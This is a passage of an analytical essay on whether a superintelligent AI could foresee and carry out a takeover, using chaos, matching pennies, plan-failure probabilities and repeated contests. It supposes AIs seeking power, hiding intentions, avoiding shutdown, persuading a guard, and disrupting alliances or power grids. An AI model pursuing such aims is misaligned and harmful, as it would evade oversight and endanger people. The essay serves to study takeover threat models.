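An AI's bid for power could resemble either case. Gradually acquiring money and influence leaves room to adjust. An open attempt to seize control may be more like planting a crop, because people might shut the AI down if it failed. The model also leaves out opponents, so its target doesn't move to escape the planner.

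### Lost contact and opponents who push back

Steering stops working soon after the controller can no longer make corrections. If the controller in the doubling example stopped pushing when the number was 0.002 away from ⅔, the number could be almost anywhere after about eight steps. AI Impacts says that controlling the weather would likewise take daily adjustments. An AI that could act only once, for example through a single remark to a guard, would need long-range prediction.

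Suppose a rival can also push the number at every step and wants to move it away from ⅔. Whatever the rival adds doubles before the controller can cancel it, so pushes just over half as large as the controller's are enough to stop the controller from keeping the number near ⅔. The rival only has to see which side of ⅔ the number is on and doesn't need a forecast. Disruption is easier than control in this example, which would help people trying to stop an AI's delicate plan. It would equally help an AI that wanted to disrupt an alliance or a power grid.

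Opponents can go further and make themselves unpredictable. Foster and Young's heads-or-tails game, usually called matching pennies, is the simplest case. If the opponent shows heads with probability p and the predictor, who wins if the coins match, shows heads with probability q, then

$$P(\text{predictor wins}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

When p is ½, the result is ½ whatever q is. Even a hypercomputer could not do better, provided the opponent's choice is truly random and stays hidden until both have played. If the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, a predictor who knows this can win 60% of games by always showing heads.

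But randomising only hides which option someone chose. It doesn't improve the options. Suppose a smuggler picks one of ten roads at random. If the police can watch one road, the smuggler gets through 90% of the time, but if they can watch nine, only 10% of the time. A superintelligence with far more resources than its opponents could beat them in this way without predicting anything they did. In chess, where both players can see the whole board, a player who chose moves at random would lose faster than one who tried to choose good moves.

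### Long plans and many small contests

Long chains of events are fragile even when each link is strong. If a fixed plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, and a single failure ruins it, the chance that the whole plan works is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$$

Better judgment that raises each step's chance of success to 95% helps a great deal, but the whole plan still has only a 36% chance of working. Being able to recover from failures helps more. If the planner notices each failure and can retry the failed step once, with the same 90% chance, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan works 82% of the time, without a better forecast of any step.

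A small advantage becomes more reliable when an agent can use it many times. Casinos, for example, profit from a small edge over many roulette spins without predicting any individual spin. Similarly, someone with a 55% chance of winning each of 1,000 independent contests can expect to win 550, with a standard deviation of about 16, and has about a 99.9% chance of winning a majority.

That calculation assumes the contests are independent. If the same unforeseen event could decide many of them together, they might amount to only 11 independent contests, and the chance of winning a majority would drop to 63%. The contestant must also be able to survive its losses. If a single defeat would end the campaign, a 55% chance in each contest gives only a 0.25% chance of lasting through ten. A trading company can continue after a day of losses, but an AI that has to hide its intentions may be unable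 to continue after one failure.

### What a strategist would have to foresee

Someone watching an amateur play a strong chess program can be almost certain that the program will win without being able to predict its next move. Predicting the result is different from predicting the course of the game, but stories about a superintelligence's foresight often conflate the two.

To plan every step from a remark to a takeover, an AI would have to accurately forecast a long sequence of specific events, including how people would respond to them. Nobody has shown that AI can do this, and each chaotic process or randomising opponent along the way makes it less plausible. An AI that reacts to events as they happen doesn't need this ability, so lacking it would not make such an AI safe.

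Chess ratings can support a confident forecast of who will win a match because they are based on thousands of games played under the same rules. There is no comparable record of conflicts between people and a superintelligence. A confident forecast that AI would win such a conflict has to rest on measured advantages in resources, speed and particular skills, together with an argument that those advantages would together be enough to win and that people couldn't offset them with AI of their own.

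The easiest of these questions to test is whether AI makes better strategic decisions than people. Forecasting tournaments, in which the best systems have roughly matched professionals, test only part of this, because contestants don't act on their forecasts or face opponents who respond. Beating human strategists also wouldn't show that an AI was certain to win a larger conflict. A 55% chance of winning is an advantage, but it leaves a 45% chance of losing a single decisive contest.

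Researchers could test Barak and Edelman's two firms in simulated markets. An AI would run some of the firms alone, while human executives ran the others with the same AI as an adviser. Each firm would start with equal resources, and the researchers would repeat the contest many times over simulated periods from one month to ten years. The results would support Barak and Edelman's argument if the AI's decisions lost their advantage as the periods grew longer. They would support the critics if the AI-run firms' lead grew because early gains made later ones possible, even if the AI could not predict the market ten years ahead.
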